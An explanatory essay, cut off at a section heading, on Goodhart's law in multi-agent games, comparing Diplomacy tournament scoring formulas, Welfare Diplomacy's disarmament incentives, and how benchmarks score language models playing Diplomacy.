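# Goodhart's law in multi-agent games: when control and welfare scores stop tracking what designers intended

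## What a game score stands for and why optimising it can go wrong

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the remark about monetary policy in 1975, and writers on education, management and machine learning have since taken it up. Games are convenient for studying it because they usually have a score. A designer or tournament organiser decides how players earn points, and the players look for ways to earn them. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the game to bring about, the *proxy* is the score that stands in for it, and *optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely players search for ways to raise that score. Having several players adds a difficulty, because each player's score also depends on the actions of others who are trying to raise their own.

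### Diplomacy, and the kinds of game it can be

Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and war that Allan Calhamer published in 1959. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 scoring locations, called *supply centres*, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. After the autumn moves of each game year, a player may keep no more units (armies and fleets) than centres, so a player who loses a centre usually loses a unit too. Before each round of moves, the players talk, often in private, and may promise one another anything, but no rule binds them to their promises. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The game uses no dice. A lone unit cannot push out a defender of equal strength, but units may support another player's attack, so players rarely make much progress without an ally.

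How much the players' interests conflict depends on how the organiser scores the result. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is always others' loss. Diplomacy is zero-sum if the organiser divides a fixed prize, say 100 points, among the seven players. (A fixed total of 100 is equivalent to a total of zero because one can subtract the same amount from every score.) Two players can still gain together at the expense of the other five, so alliances make sense even here. In a *general-sum* game, all players can gain or lose together. The variant Welfare Diplomacy is general-sum because it rewards players for centres they do not use for soldiers, so a long war can lower everyone's score.

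A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. Suppose two neighbours must each decide whether to withdraw an army from their border. If both withdraw, each scores 3. If only one withdraws, the other invades and scores 5, while the one who withdrew scores 0. If both stay, each scores 1. Staying scores higher whatever the neighbour does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to stay, and each scores 1 when both could have scored 3. An equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good. The designers of a scoring rule determine which outcomes are stable, usually without working out what those outcomes are.

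### Purpose, win condition and score

"The aim of the game" can mean three things. The first is the designer's purpose, such as an enjoyable evening of scheming among friends or, for a research group, a test of whether AI agents can keep agreements. The second is the win condition in the rules, which in Diplomacy is holding 18 centres. The third is the score used to rank players, compare programs or train them. The win condition and the score nearly coincide in chess, but not in Diplomacy, where many games end with nobody on 18 centres. A tournament organiser therefore needs a further rule to rank the seven players, and several rival formulas exist.

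A sceptic could reply that optimising a game's score cannot go wrong because the score is not a proxy for anything. In football, success consists of scoring more goals than the other side, rather than something hidden that goals only estimate. On this view, a player who maximises the score has achieved exactly the aim of the game.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020), in *Games*, draws a distinction that partly answers the objection. The *goal* of a game is the target a player aims at during play, and the *purpose* is the player's reason for playing at all. For a professional poker player the two coincide, and Nguyen calls this achievement play. At a party they may differ. Someone who plays Charades so aggressively that everybody else is miserable may reach the goal but defeat the purpose, which was to have fun. In what Nguyen calls striving play, people take up an interest in winning for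 the sake of the struggle. As evidence that striving play exists, *Précis of Games* cites "stupid games" such as Twister, in which falling over is the funny part, but only if the player was really trying to stay up.

The sceptic is right that the score is the goal during play, and players who chase it are doing nothing wrong. The design depends on their chasing it. Nguyen notes that a striving player who always kept the purpose of playing in mind would have reason to throw away a win to prolong the contest, and could never become absorbed in it. A designer therefore cannot fix a bad score by asking players to try less hard. In Nguyen's account, designers set players' motivations through the scoring system, and Diplomacy "focuses us on a Machiavellian style of deceit". If wholehearted pursuit of points makes for a dull evening, or a tournament that ranks the wrong people first, the designer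 should examine the scoring rule.

Goal and purpose can also become hard to tell apart. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not met their daily step counts. He sees this mainly as a danger outside games, where people cannot drop the goal at the end of the evening. *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, a published reply, questions that boundary. It argues that Nguyen relies on a picture of stable, enduring selves that his own account undermines, and concludes that games are more like life, and both are riskier, than one might hope. Ratings and leaderboards give the reply some support because they outlast any single game and players take them into the rest of their lives, much as the couple did with their step counts. For a program trained on a score, the distinction lies elsewhere, because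 the purpose belongs to the people who built the training environment and the program learns only from the score.

### Goodhart's remark and the popular version

The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its own research traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to Goodhart's "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper in the volume from the bank's July 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart claimed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". To control inflation, central banks had each targeted the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without giving its origin, Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the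 breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. He describes his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and also called it throwaway in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities, and follows an earlier version by Keith Hoskin. Goodhart's original was more cautious, describing a tendency in the regularity between two quantities rather than saying that the measure itself stops being good. Neither version gives a reason, but Goodhart later explained that people under a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it, while the authorities who set the target have an incentive to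 tolerate manipulation so that they can claim success. The original case therefore already involved several parties reacting to one number.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that can produce the effect. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold. A higher threshold means stronger optimisation of M. In the examples that follow, a Diplomacy organiser wants to find the most skilful negotiators, and the metric is the number of supply centres each player holds at the end.

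*Regressional* Goodhart can occur whenever a metric is imperfect. Selecting for a high M selects for a high G and also for whatever else raised M. The winner of a single evening is probably a good negotiator, and probably also benefited from a neighbour's blunder. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric. It is also the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that Bayesian reasoning can overcome it, which here means reducing each high score by the amount that luck probably contributed.

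*Extremal* Goodhart arises because the relationship between M and G may hold only over the observed range. Between four and ten centres, having more may well mean better diplomacy, but a player with 17 may owe the last several to opponents who had stopped sending in orders. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The regulator may have fitted too simple a rule, leaving out terms that are small in ordinary cases but large in unusual ones. Or the world may behave differently outside the observed range, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* ranks extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sudden.

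Selection alone can cause either of those, but *causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Good negotiators tend to finish with more centres because other players trust them. A coach who teaches a beginner to grab undefended centres in the last year raises the beginner's count without improving their negotiating. A teacher who alters the marks on a test is the crudest example. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator can make this mistake while understanding the original relationship perfectly, because the intervention changes it. In their example, a builder's windmills slow the wind that the site survey had measured.

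*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. Suppose two friends enter a tournament and agree that whichever of them is behind in the final year will hand over centres to the other. The organiser's metric then partly measures friendship. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the regulator's reward creates the motive, as in that story, from cases where an agent already wants something else and exploits the regulator's known selection method. Adversarial failures may work through any of the other mechanisms. Manheim later subdivided the failures that require several agents.

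The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises this overlap, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, because Goodhart was describing relationships that collapsed, not noisy metrics that merely overstate how good the top scorers are. The milder case is still useful to someone designing a score, because it gives a baseline for how much a high score will overstate what it is meant to measure when nobody is cheating and nothing unusual has happened.

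### How much of a high score is error

The simplest model of that baseline is

M = G + error.

Let G and the error be independent, each following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. A strategy scores M = 4. How good should the organiser expect it to be? G and the error have identical distributions, so nothing in the score favours one explanation over the other, and each accounts on average for half of the total. The expected value of G is 2. More generally, for normal distributions with mean 0,

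expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)),

so an error with three times the variance of G would leave an expected G of 1. The winner is always a disappointment compared with its score. But expected G still rises with every increase in M, and the organiser who has to choose does best to choose the top scorer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found, however, that in the normally distributed case the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring candidates falls towards zero as one keeps a smaller fraction of them, though extremely slowly. The top scores are bunched together, so the small differences between them reveal little about which candidate is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign, since the goal itself keeps improving. They also drop the assumption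 that G and the error are independent, and find that the result still holds when the two are jointly normal, provided that G varies more than the error does.

The result is different when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In Diplomacy, such an error might come from an opponent who resigns and gives away a whole country. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a goal G spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law, so the probability of an error larger than x shrinks like x raised to a fixed negative power. As the threshold for M rises, expected G first climbs, then falls sharply, and ends up at one half, its average without selection.

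Comparing the best possible candidate (G = 1) with the worst (G = 0) shows why. To reach a threshold m, the best needs an error of at least m − 1 and the worst an error of at least m. With the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the chance of an error exceeding x falls as x to the power −2.5. At a threshold of 1.1, the best candidate is therefore about 400 times as likely to pass as the worst. At 10 it is only 30 percent more likely to pass, and at 100 only 2.5 percent. When the threshold is high, passing takes a very large error, which a bad candidate is about as likely to have as a good one. Under a bell curve, each further unit of error is so much less likely that the good candidate's advantage grows as the threshold rises.

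El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning from the power-law case about how selective to be. If M and G have a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive, and safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures depend on the tail. An unlimited tail only loosely describes a control count in Diplomacy, which cannot exceed 34, while a score that adds up points year after year has more room for extreme values. An organiser needs to know how the error is distributed to mark down high scores correctly, but the far tail has the fewest past games to learn from.

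With independent errors, over-selection at worst wastes the effort and returns the organiser to an average candidate. Real harm requires the error to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but has its heaviest tail where G is worst. Pushing M upwards then drives expected G down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example, with a goal that cannot fall below zero and errors that tend to be large when G is small. Expected G shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, and it shrinks *faster* when the error has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what the independent case would lead one to expect. (They reserve the word "strong" for this fall to the minimum. The 2024 paper had already used it for the independent power-law case, which the later one classes as "weak".)

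Independence looks like the least safe assumption in games, because players look for errors they can exploit, and an exploit may raise the score by damaging what the score was meant to track. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple interaction of this general kind, between a recommendation algorithm and a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored each with a measure that underestimated the drift. This was the only flaw they built into the measure, but it was large. The measure set the resistance of the user's original taste to past exposure at 50, ten times the true value of 5. Across the candidates, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and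 Hoang call the example suggestive, but not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law holds in practice.

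## Scoring control: supply-centre counts in Diplomacy

Under the rules of Diplomacy, either one player wins outright (a *solo*) or the survivors agree to stop and "share equally in a draw". Everyone else loses. These results are enough for a casual game, but a tournament organiser has to rank dozens of people after a few games each, and many of those games stop only because time has run out.

Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, an essay by a Finnish player who has judged tournaments, argues that under a strict reading of the rules, an unfinished game doesn't show who played well, because any player still on the board might have gone on to win. Scoring only eliminations would take a great many games and would favour whoever drew a country that is hard to attack early. Organisers therefore score the board when time runs out, and centres are the obvious thing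 to count because they are easy to count, each one supports a unit, and the win condition is itself a number of centres. The essay attributes "something like 80%" of success in high-level games to centres, but this is an experienced player's guess. Of the fifty or so tournament formulas in World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System* list, about two thirds include a centre count, and only four rely purely on draws.

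The essay also gives a good reason to distrust the count. In a full game, a player who expands quickly alarms the neighbours, who then unite against that player. If the organiser stops the game before this happens, the fast grower keeps the centres, while a player who grew slowly to avoid provoking a coalition gets no credit for the restraint.

### Three formulas and one position

*Draw-size scoring* gives a sole winner all the points and otherwise splits them equally among the survivors, regardless of how many centres each holds. *Tournament Scoring*, a series of posts on a Diplomacy blog, traces the simplest version to Calhamer, who gave one point for a solo, a quarter of a point each for a four-way draw, and so on. The series also notes that short tournaments produce a lot of ties, because different results can add up to the same total. On a 100-point scale, one solo is worth 100 points,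 but so are two two-way draws, or a two-way draw and two four-way draws. Organisers often break these ties with bonus points for centres.

*Sum-of-squares scoring* also gives everything to a solo winner. Without one, each player's share is the square of their centres divided by the sum of all players' squares:

share = S² / (sum of S² over all players).

ManorCon scoring, which takes its name from a British games convention, softens this. Under the *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* rules, the organiser works out for each of the seven players

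P = S² + 4S + 16

and gives each survivor 100 × P / B points, where B is the sum of all seven values of P. Eliminated players therefore add 16 each to B, although they receive only 0.1 points for each year they played. A solo is worth 75 points, and everybody else then scores as if they had gone out in that year.

Suppose a game stops with four survivors on 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres. The squares of these counts are 144, 100, 64 and 16, which add up to 324, so the leader's sum-of-squares share is 144/324. The ManorCon values are 208, 156, 112 and 48 for the survivors and a combined 48 for the three eliminated players, which add up to 572.

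| Centres | Draw-size (%) | Sum-of-squares (%) | ManorCon (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25.0 | 44.4 | 36.4 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 30.9 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 25.0 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

The two formulas that count centres are more similar than they look. When players own all 34 centres, B equals the sum of the squares plus 248 (4 × 34 for the middle term and 7 × 16 for the constant). ManorCon scoring is therefore sum-of-squares with a fixed amount added to the total and a small amount given back to each survivor, which matters most to those with few centres. A player with one centre, against rivals with 17 and 16, gets 0.2 percent under sum-of-squares and 2.6 points under ManorCon.

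### What each formula rewards next

Players care about what would improve their score, so here is the leader's score after several possible events in the final year.

| Event | Final centres | Draw-size (%) | Sum-of-squares (%) | ManorCon (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12-10-8-4 | 25.0 | 44.4 | 36.4 |
| Leader takes one centre from the smallest player | 13-10-8-3 | 25.0 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
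| Leader takes one centre from the second player | 13-9-8-4 | 25.0 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Third player takes all the smallest player's centres | 12-10-12-0 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 32.7 |
| Leader takes all the smallest player's centres | 16-10-8-0 | 33.3 | 61.0 | 50.3 |

Under draw-size scoring, every other survivor gains 8.3 points when the smallest player is eliminated, no matter who takes the centres. The leader therefore has reason to help the third player eliminate the smallest. Players call this *draw-whittling*, and it can last several game years after everyone has given up on winning.

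Under sum-of-squares, the same elimination lowers the leader's score by more than 7 points, because it creates a rival with 12 centres. A leader who cannot take the weak player's centres should therefore protect that player. A single centre that brings nobody closer to 18 in the time left still adds 5 points to the leader's score if it comes from the smallest player, and nearly 7 if it comes from the runner-up. *Tournament Scoring* works through a similar ending, 12-9-8-5, in which one extra centre from the runner-up takes the leader past 50 percent, so that two such draws are worth more than a solo and a loss.

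ManorCon scoring leaves the leader with the same preferences in a weaker form. Keeping eliminated players in the total matters because, if the organiser divided the points among survivors only, each elimination would remove 16 from B and give every survivor a small bonus, which would bring back draw-whittling. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a 2022 discussion on the webDiplomacy forum, a player who posts as captainmeme spotted this flaw in a proposal to rescale another formula.

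### The players' debate

The best argument against draw-size scoring comes from two games that David Norman describes in *Scoring Draws*. In the first, at a world championship, he played England and took the north of the board while Turkey took the south, and they drew with 17 centres each. The next day, he was one of five players who had to stop fighting each other to contain France. France also finished with 17 centres, and the other five had 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2. Draw-size scoring gives Norman 50 percent for the first game and France 16.7 percent for the second, even though Norman considered France's result one of the most impressive of the tournament. Sum-of-squares scoring would have given France 80.7 percent.

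France lost points because the defenders could not risk eliminating one another while holding the line. A serious solo attempt tends to put defenders in this position, so draw-size scoring penalises players for coming close to a solo. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019), an earlier webDiplomacy thread, captainmeme defends sum-of-squares scoring by arguing that anyone aiming for a solo wants the rest of the board divided among many small powers, and that squaring the centre counts rewards a player for keeping it that way. A straight count of centres would not, because it ignores how the other players' centres are distributed. On this view, players learn from draw-size scoring to eliminate small powers, which a would-be winner often has good reason to keep alive. *Tournament Scoring* adds that draw-size scoring makes games dull, because people settle into an alliance early and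 wait for a respectable draw.

A player who posts as nopunin10did (2019) tried to test part of this in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, using data from 179 games on another site. For each game, the poster calculated the leader's sum-of-squares share from the final centres, ignoring the rule that a solo takes everything. This share very strongly predicted a solo, while the size of the surviving group and the number of eliminations did not. As the poster concedes, part of the result is true by definition, since a solo winner has at least 18 centres and nobody in a draw does. The test also leaves open the problem Goodhart described, because the site scored all these games by draw size and so nobody in the sample was trying to raise a sum-of-squares share. The regression shows that the share is associated with closeness to a solo when players ignore it, but not whether it still would be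 if they fought over every stray centre.

The best case for draw-size scoring concerns the weakest players. A player reduced to one centre may hold the piece that stops somebody else from winning, and draw-size scoring gives that player as many points as anyone else in the draw. One contributor to the 2019 thread worked out that under sum-of-squares, a player with a single centre gets between 1/546 and 1/184 of the points, while a leader with 17 centres can get 85 percent for a failed attempt to win. Small powers then have little reason to go on defending. The earlier argument began with an essay by swordsman3003 in favour of draw-size scoring. In a later webDiplomacy thread, *How often do games draw?*, he calls players giving up in mid-game the number one problem with online Diplomacy, since one person who quits can ruin the game for six others. Players are often crippled early, so a formula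 that gives crippled powers almost nothing affects a lot of people.

Norman, who also dislikes draw-size scoring, makes a related objection to counting centres. The five defenders in his second game could either hold the line together or let France win, and he did not believe that Italy, with 6 centres, had done three times as well as Russia, with 2. (Squaring the counts would have made it nine times.) Counting centres also gives the defenders a reason to take them from each other when they most need to cooperate. Norman would rather have players declare a draw between alliances, then split the points equally between the alliances and equally within each one. France would have received half the points and each of the five defenders a tenth.

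Both sides appeal to the rulebook. Supporters of draw-size scoring quote "share equally", which sum-of-squares plainly violates. captainmeme replies that sharing a draw equally does not imply that a small draw is better than a large one, and thinks the rule more likely meant that every draw counts the same, with something like 100 points for a solo, 10 for any draw and nothing for a loss. *Tournament Scoring* takes much the same position. That reading seems more natural for a boxed game whose designer had no league table in mind. But captainmeme admits that a site with long-term ratings needs the points in each game to add up to a fixed total, or people could climb by playing more often. Sharing a fixed total equally among the players in a draw is draw-size scoring, which leads to draw-whittling.

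A player new to sum-of-squares scoring reported in the 2022 thread that players with one or two centres had no reason to fight on, while strong players had a large incentive to fight over centres that were useless for winning or drawing. The same player had also seen draw-size scoring punish bold play. One suggestion in the 2019 thread was to award half the points by sum-of-squares and half by draw size. In the 12-10-8-4 position, the leader would then score 34.7 percent, or 35.2 percent if the third player took all of the smallest player's centres. The effects of the two formulas nearly cancel, so the leader has little incentive to help or prevent the elimination. The leader would still gain by taking a useless centre, but only half as much as under sum-of-squares alone.

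webDiplomacy's own history supplies a cautionary example. An earlier formula on the site, points per supply centre, shared the points in proportion to centres if somebody soloed but equally if the game was a draw. Imagine an ending in which the leader can reach 18 while the others hold 12 and 4. The player on 12 would get 33.3 percent for stopping the leader and drawing, but 35.3 percent for letting the solo happen. The site dropped the formula because of these "strong seconds", who helped another player to win in return for more centres. No one had intended to pay people for losing. A fixed finishing time creates a similar opening, and a writer in the magazine Diplomacy World, who favours some credit for centres when time runs out, wants to cap it at 18, having seen players collect five or six centres on the last move by arrangement with a rival.

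None of these writers compared the same people under different formulas. Their evidence is arithmetic on incentives and long experience of the game, and the arithmetic is more reliable. It shows how a player who wants points should change their play, but how much people actually change depends on whether they understand the formula and care about it. *Tournament Scoring* mentions a world champion who won the title without really understanding the scoring.

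### Every scored tournament as a variant

The same series argues that every tournament game is a variant of Diplomacy because it belongs to a tournament. A player's best move may depend on results at other tables, and may even be to help someone else win. Fixed end dates also change the game, and Arkenstone Publishing is similarly tempted to classify tournament play, with its "last year mad centre grab", as a separate set of rules. captainmeme is relaxed about this, arguing that good players adapt to the scoring formula just as they adapt to playing with or without messages, which nobody considers cheating.

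The choice of formula still matters because people use the result to draw conclusions beyond the game. An organiser who announces the best Diplomacy player in Europe, or a research group that reports a program's strategic ability, assumes that skill at the scored variant carries over to the ability they meant to measure. The more the two differ, the less useful the ranking is to them.

### Scores for AI players

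Research groups face the organiser's problem more acutely because they want to compare many programs using few, resource-intensive games. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play *no-press* Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages, and evaluated it by sum-of-squares. They report that it outperformed Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program, after fine-tuning on 1.5 percent of the data Cicero needed.

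Sum-of-squares scoring has two advantages: every game yields a graded result, and because the seven shares add up to 100 percent, a program that averages more than 14.3 percent is beating the average seat at the table. But the average doesn't show how a program gets its points. A program that solos in three games out of ten and scores nothing in the rest averages 30 percent, while one that always finishes second with 10 centres in our 12-10-8-4 position averages 30.9 percent without ever winning. Judging whether a program can win therefore requires the solo rate as well. Some programs also train on centre-based rewards, and the count then influences their play much more than when it is used only to evaluate them.

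Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets ordinary language models play the full game, messages included, without special training. They score each model by adding three terms:

game score = last year alive + centres held in that year + (final year − year of winning, for a winner only).

In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, the tested model always plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, in 20 games that run to 1925 at the latest. They do not state where they start counting the years, but their published averages, from 29 to 41, fit a count from 1900. By that count, a France that keeps only its three starting centres until 1925 scores 25 + 3 = 28. A France that expands to, say, 15 centres, then collapses and is eliminated in 1918 scores 18. A different starting year would leave this 10-point gap unchanged.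 One year of survival is worth as much as one centre, and only centres held at the end count.

The formula also gives little extra credit for a late solo victory. A France with 17 centres in 1925 scores 42, and one that completes a solo that year scores 43, because the bonus for winning early is then zero. Under sum-of-squares, the last centre would have been worth at least 14 percentage points. A solo in 1915 scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. The formula is also not zero-sum. If all seven players survived to 1925 and held every centre between them, their scores would total 7 × 25 + 34 = 209, whereas each early elimination lowers the total by the years lost. Seven agents trying to maximise this total would have a good reason to leave one another alone, even though Diplomacy is a game of conquest.

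The scores ranked the models in a plausible order. OpenAI's o3 led with an average of 41.2, and the smallest models came last. The scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. But the lowest average, 29.4, is only slightly better than the score for doing nothing for 25 years, so the lowest-scoring models may all have survived quietly and differed by only a centre or two.

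The score also leaves out most of the diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether four models kept their promises in eight games each. Kimi-K2 broke about 51 percent of its promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash about 35 percent, yet their benchmark scores, 40.6 and 39.5, are indistinguishable within the margin of error. The judge was only moderately consistent, so the percentages are rough. Good relations may even lower a model's score. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when messages were not allowed, but by a negligible 0.65 when they were. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3, which stayed on better terms with its neighbours, became reluctant to take territory from allies. This is only a hypothesis about one pair of models, but if it is right, a group using the score to find the most trustworthy ally would rate o3 lower because it treated its allies well.

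### Passive play and its causes

The game score heavily rewards sitting still, but it cannot have caused the passive play seen in many of the models. The usual sign of passivity is a high share of *hold* orders, which keep a unit where it is, and smaller models in the harness often gave them more than half the time. The printed prompts set each model the goal of controlling 18 centres, adding "Nothing else will do", and never mention the game score. Duffy and colleagues did not train the models on it either. Because the players neither see the score nor learn from it, it can mislead only the people who read the results.

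Their prompt experiment shows that much of the passivity depended on the prompts. They rewrote the instructions three times in an increasingly aggressive tone, ending with lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". The share of hold orders from one model, Mistral-Small, fell from 58.9 percent to 45.8, then 40.8, then 24.1 percent. With the final prompts, Devstral-Small playing France won nine games out of ten, against three out of ten with the original prompts, and captured nearly twice as many centres. Ten games a side is a small sample, though a difference this large would rarely arise by luck. The later prompts also included more examples of how to order support for an attack, and the models' orders succeeded more often, so some of the gain may have come from better orders rather than greater aggression.

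The jump in wins shows that the models had been playing below their ability, measured by the win condition in their own prompts. It also means that the benchmark ranks a combination of model and prompt. Duffy and colleagues ranked the models using the plainer prompts to capture how they behave "out-of-the-box", which is defensible, but a low score does not establish the limit of what a model can do. Hold orders are also an imperfect sign of timidity, since Norman's five defenders had good reason to do little else.

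The evidence from a stronger and more recent model is less clear. In Chan's observational study *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a Diplomacy variant set in China's Warring States period. A state wins by holding 14 of the 27 centres, or by having the most after 20 rounds. In the 11 control games, 44.3 percent of the state of Han's orders were holds. Chan calls this a "turtle tendency", an innate bias towards defence.

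The evidence for calling this "innate" is limited. The figure covers 228 orders for one state, the smallest and weakest on the map, which starts with two centres and won none of the study's 61 games. Staying put may have been sensible. The control prompt also asked Han to consider "the greatest threat to your survival", which does little to encourage risk-taking, and Chan acknowledges that the prompt was itself strategic.

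The win rule could also matter, at least for states other than Han. Control games lasted 19.6 rounds on average, so most must have reached or nearly reached the round limit, when having the most centres is enough to win. Yan, whose persona lists defence as an advantage and passivity as a weakness, won seven of the 11. A cautious state can do well under this rule without getting near 14 centres. The rule doesn't explain Han, which had little prospect of finishing first on any count.

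Han's behaviour also changed while the win rule stayed the same. In games where Chan gave Han a tarot reading before each round, its share of hold orders rose to 61.2 percent. When Chan tested the same prompts on 40 isolated board positions, without the memories that agents carry from game to game, the difference in holding disappeared. Chan concludes that the difference comes from accumulated memory and interaction between the players. But each condition was a single run of games that built on one another, so the history of that run could account for some of the difference.

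Neither study varied the scoring alone. Duffy and colleagues changed the advice, and Chan changed what one player reflected on. To test how scoring affects these models, an experimenter could give the same model the same 12-10-8-4 position with a year left to play, announce draw-size scoring in half the games and sum-of-squares in the other half, and compare how the leader plays. If the announced score affects its play, the leader should help eliminate the smallest player under draw-size scoring and protect that player from the others under sum-of-squares. A leader that held its position under both would be playing its default strategy regardless of the score.

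## Scoring welfare: points for disarming in Welfare Diplomacy

Draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring both divide a fixed number of points among the players. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) drops the fixed total and gives players points for centres they do not use to support soldiers. Its purpose is to test what it calls cooperative capabilities, the skills that help agents achieve goals they share with other agents, rather than to rank Diplomacy players. It measures how well agents cooperate by the welfare of the whole group.

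### Why the control count had to go

Mukobi and colleagues set three criteria for a suitable game. First, all the players must be able to do better by working together, and it must be rational for each of them to do so. Formally, some Nash equilibria should *Pareto-dominate* others, meaning that at least one player is better off and nobody is worse off. Second, skilled play should depend more on cooperation among all players than on betrayal or alliances against the rest. Third, players should face bargaining problems, in which they prefer different *Pareto-efficient* outcomes (those that no other outcome Pareto-dominates) and may all end up with something worse if they cannot agree.

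Standard Diplomacy fails all three. Because the total is fixed, every outcome is Pareto-efficient, and the seven players cannot gain or lose as a group. Every alliance works against another player, so a good player spends much of the game deceiving people. Mukobi and colleagues rejected draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring for the same reasons.

Mukobi and colleagues also considered a less drastic change: ending the game after a fixed number of years and scoring each player by an increasing but concave function of their centres, such as the square root, so that each additional centre is worth less than the one before. A player with five centres would gain 0.21 points by taking a sixth but lose 0.24 by dropping to four, so a war with even odds of gaining or losing a centre would be slightly unfavourable. A more sharply curved function would discourage fighting more. This game might well meet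 all three criteria as written, but they objected that it would be too easy. Players could occupy the neutral centres (those that nobody owns at the start) and then stay where they were, protected by their own armies. They wanted players to have to give up that protection, because doing so requires a plan for disarming that nobody is tempted to break.

### The rules

Welfare Diplomacy changes three rules. After each Winter, when players build and disband units, every player receives *welfare points* equal to the supply centres they hold minus the units they have on the board. The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if somebody has 18 centres. Each player aims to maximise their own total, so nobody wins. Players may keep fewer units than their centres would support, and they never lose points.

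Each centre therefore adds one point a year to a player's score, and each unit subtracts one. If a unit only saves one centre from capture, the two points cancel out. If a unit captures a centre and then disbands, it subtracts a point once, while the centre adds a point every year until the game ends. Welfare points still partly measure control, and conquest still raises a player's score if the player can disarm afterwards without losing the territory.

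The group's total each year is the number of centres that players own minus the number of units on the board, so it can never exceed 34. The total doesn't change when one player takes a centre from another. War lowers it only through the units that players keep to fight, so conquering an undefended neighbour with few units hardly affects it.

### Disarmament as an equilibrium

Mukobi and colleagues could not solve the full game, so they proved a theorem about a toy version with at least six players. Each player starts with one unit on a single home centre, which borders one neutral centre. All the neutral centres border one another. In the first year, every player moves into their own neutral centre. They then stay there until an agreed year *k*, when they all disband their units. If any player departs from this plan, the others seize that player's centres.

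According to the theorem, this plan is a Nash equilibrium in a game of *T* years for every *k* except *T* − 2, and disarming a year earlier is always better for everybody. Each player has two centres and one unit before disarming, which earns one point a year, and two centres and no units afterwards, which earns two. Each player's total is therefore 2*T* − *k* + 1. In a ten-year game, players score 20 each if they disarm in the first year and 11 each if they wait until the last Winter.

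The exception is a group that disarms two years before the final year, in year 8 of a ten-year game. Suppose one player keeps the existing unit that Winter and builds another, scoring 0 for the year instead of 2. In year 9 the two units take two undefended centres, and the player, now with four centres, keeps one unit and scores 3. In year 10 the player disbands it and scores 4. The player earns 7 points over the three years, compared with 6 for staying with the plan. This gain depends on the game ending in year 10, because in a longer game the others would take everything back the following year.

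The late equilibrium is easy to maintain because nobody is defenceless while the game lasts. The early one gives higher scores, but to maintain it the players must be able to rearm together and punish a cheat. Mukobi and colleagues conclude that reaching a better equilibrium takes more cooperative capability, which is their best reason for using welfare to measure that capability. The argument depends on the players being in equilibrium. A group that would never punish anybody can also disarm in the first year and score 20 each, provided nobody cheats.

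A second theorem covers bargaining. If two players border the same neutral centre and only one can have it, there are two efficient equilibria. In each, the player who gets the centre earns twice as much as the other. Both equilibria are better than fighting over the centre until the game ends.

### Rearming in year 8

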